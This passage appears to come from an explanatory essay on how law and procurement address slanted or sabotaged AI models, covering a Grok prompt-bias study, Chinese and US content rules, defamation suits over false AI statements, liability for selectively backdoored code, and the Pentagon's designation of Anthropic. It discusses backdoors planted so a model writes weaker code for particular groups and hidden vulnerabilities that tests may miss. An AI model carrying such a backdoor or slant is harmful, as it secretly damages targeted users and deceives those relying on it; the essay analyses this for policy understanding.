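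Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, doubt that these duties cover political slant. They tested the "Explain this post" button on X, which has Grok add context to other people's posts. Using X's published prompt, they ran Grok five times on each of 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's statements backed the posts opposing abortion rights about 24 percentage points more often than the posts supporting them. They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

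This is unusually good evidence of what caused a slant, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the slant, because the instruction doesn't mention abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that bias of this kind is still legal in the EU. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but neither X's button nor an ordinary assistant has that declared purpose, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

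### Two governments that set rules for content

China regulates the answers themselves. Article 4 of its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. An official can find a breach from the answer alone, without showing harm, falsehood or intent. An accurate account of the detention camps in Xinjiang could therefore break the rule, and a developer could comply by slanting the account.

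The same article requires developers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity or belief when they choose data and train models. Read literally, it would forbid DeepSeek from releasing a model that writes weaker code for Tibetans. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't protect a Tibetan group abroad that runs a downloaded copy.

The American rules bind federal agencies as customers. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. To show a breach, an agency would need evidence of a slant, of intent and of concealment. The order also requires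 neutrality in general and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, so a company that wants a contract can infer that officials are most likely to look for a slant in that direction.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the order into their contracts. Agencies were to ask suppliers for a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the rules. They could also ask for things such as system prompts and bias test results. Most of this evidence comes from the supplier, and a narrow slant could go unnoticed in all of it. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. It can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company whose service breaks Article 4 may not be able to.

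### Why libel law rarely covers slant

To win a defamation suit, a person generally has to show that someone made a false statement about him to others and that it damaged his reputation. In the United States, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over false claims its AI had made about him. Google replied that he had not identified anyone who saw or believed them and had not shown actual malice. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on 24 July, a Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case. According to Claims Journal (2026), she left its most novel questions for later, including Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. Starbuck says the chatbot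 told him so. The judge wrote that it would be premature to rule out that the AI can "review and understand its own programming".

A chatbot's confession is poor evidence, since models sometimes confess falsely. But the ruling could allow Starbuck's lawyers to obtain internal messages and training records, which would be much better evidence. The ruling doesn't help much in predicting who will win. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which discusses the case, describes Delaware's rules for getting past this stage as unusually permissive. Starbuck had earlier filed a similar suit against Meta. They settled in August 2025, and he then advised the company on AI bias.

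The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had linked him to fraud and embezzlement, and lost because he couldn't prove actual malice, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in the search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. It may have an easier case than Walters, because a private business usually has to prove only negligence. The company says that customers cancelled contracts because of the false claim.

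A German regional court held Google responsible for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users could check the answers. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court replied that summaries would be pointless if users had to check them. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling.

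None of these cases would help Elena Marsh, the invented mayor, because the hostile profile of her contains no false statement. Some courts recognise libel by implication, where true facts are arranged to suggest something false. She might have a claim of that kind if an assistant mentioned the state investigation without its result, but the hostile profile includes the result. As a public official, she would also have to prove that somebody at the company knew of the false impression or was reckless about it, even though no employee had read the answer.

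A politician has no claim over flattering profiles of her opponent. A refusal to help someone isn't a statement about them, so it can't be libel either. Large groups such as Republicans or Uyghurs generally can't sue, because a claim about the whole group doesn't identify any one member. There are good reasons for these limits, since politicians who could sue over emphasis would sue newspapers first.

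### Sabotage and faulty code

Whether flawed code is a crime or just a faulty product depends on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors would have to identify a person who intended the damage. This is difficult with a selective backdoor, because that person may have tampered with the model a year before it wrote the flawed code, and may never have heard of the victim. Tests showing that an assistant writes weaker code for Tibetans wouldn't be enough, but training examples traced to that person, along with a message explaining their purpose, might be. Anyone who later breaks in through the flaw commits a crime, even if the flaw was accidental.

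A victim who claims a product was defective doesn't have to prove intent. The EU's revised directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but a court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. They don't have to show that other users got better code, so a single unsafe sign-in page might be enough.

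But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. The most likely political targets, such as ministries, parties and newspapers, would have to rely on their contracts with the supplier, which often limit liability, or on other national law.

### Officials who act without proof

Each of these laws requires proof that something has happened or is likely to happen. A government that buys or restricts software can act sooner, on the grounds that a supplier could do harm.

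On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the report's main recommendations, which are to bar the models from government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies and others from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Booz Allen had also called for a ban on the models in government work.

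When the inquiry began, Moolenaar said that these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). The final report warns more cautiously that ordinary security tests might miss problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part "a bit handwavy" because the same is true of any AI system. He thinks the bigger danger is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models because they are good enough and cheaper. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token.

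The companies the committees questioned have taken precautions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the digital fingerprints of model files. The fingerprints can't reveal a backdoor the developer put in before releasing a file, but treating the output as untrusted could catch both planted and accidental flaws if the checks are good enough.

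The Pentagon's case against Anthropic concerned restrictions the company had announced openly. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted it for all lawful uses. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic was the first American company publicly given this label under laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

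On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, and that Anthropic's motive did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because the company could enforce its restrictions through training, the Pentagon had reason to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

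A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had struck down the other designation on 27 August. The law in her case is narrower. It requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith is not one. The difference between the laws can explain why the two courts read them differently, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

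On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

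### Is the ability to do harm enough?

The best argument for acting on capability alone is that proof may come too late or never. Some backdoors could escape any practical test, and Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI are hard to enforce when manipulation is rare. A customer also doesn't need as much proof as a court, because nobody has a right to supply a weapons system, and a ministry that waits for proof of sabotage may not get it until a war. If tampering had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected loss would be $10 million, so paying $5 million to replace the supplier would look sensible even though the supplier is almost certainly innocent.

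The weakness in this argument is that the new supplier can tamper with its model too. If the chance of a loss is 0.8 in 1,000 with the new supplier, switching reduces the expected loss by only $2 million and isn't worth the price. The decision depends on the difference in risk between the suppliers, which capability can't establish because every developer can influence its own model. Officials need other evidence to choose between them, such as a supplier's record, its security or the government it answers to. The House chairs have an argument of this kind, since Chinese companies are subject to Chinese law. But a Chinese developer can't change weights that an American company has already downloaded, whereas a company that runs its assistant on its own servers can change it overnight.

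If the capability alone is enough to blacklist a supplier, and every supplier has it, officials can blacklist whichever one they dislike. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. She didn't think Congress meant the law to cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Such a rule also rewards companies for hiding their restrictions, because the Pentagon would have less reason to act against them. An official who can blacklist a developer could also use that threat to demand more favorable answers about the government, which would create the kind of slant these powers ought to prevent.

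The Pentagon's defenders can reply that the restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, so the risk was more than theoretical. That is a good reason to buy a different model for those tasks, but a weaker reason to stop every defence contractor from using Claude in its work for the Pentagon, including work the restrictions don't affect. Officials could reduce the danger of retaliation by applying the same written criteria to every supplier, limiting an exclusion to systems where a refusal would be dangerous, and hearing from the company before they decide. The majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision, but the company maintains that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections.
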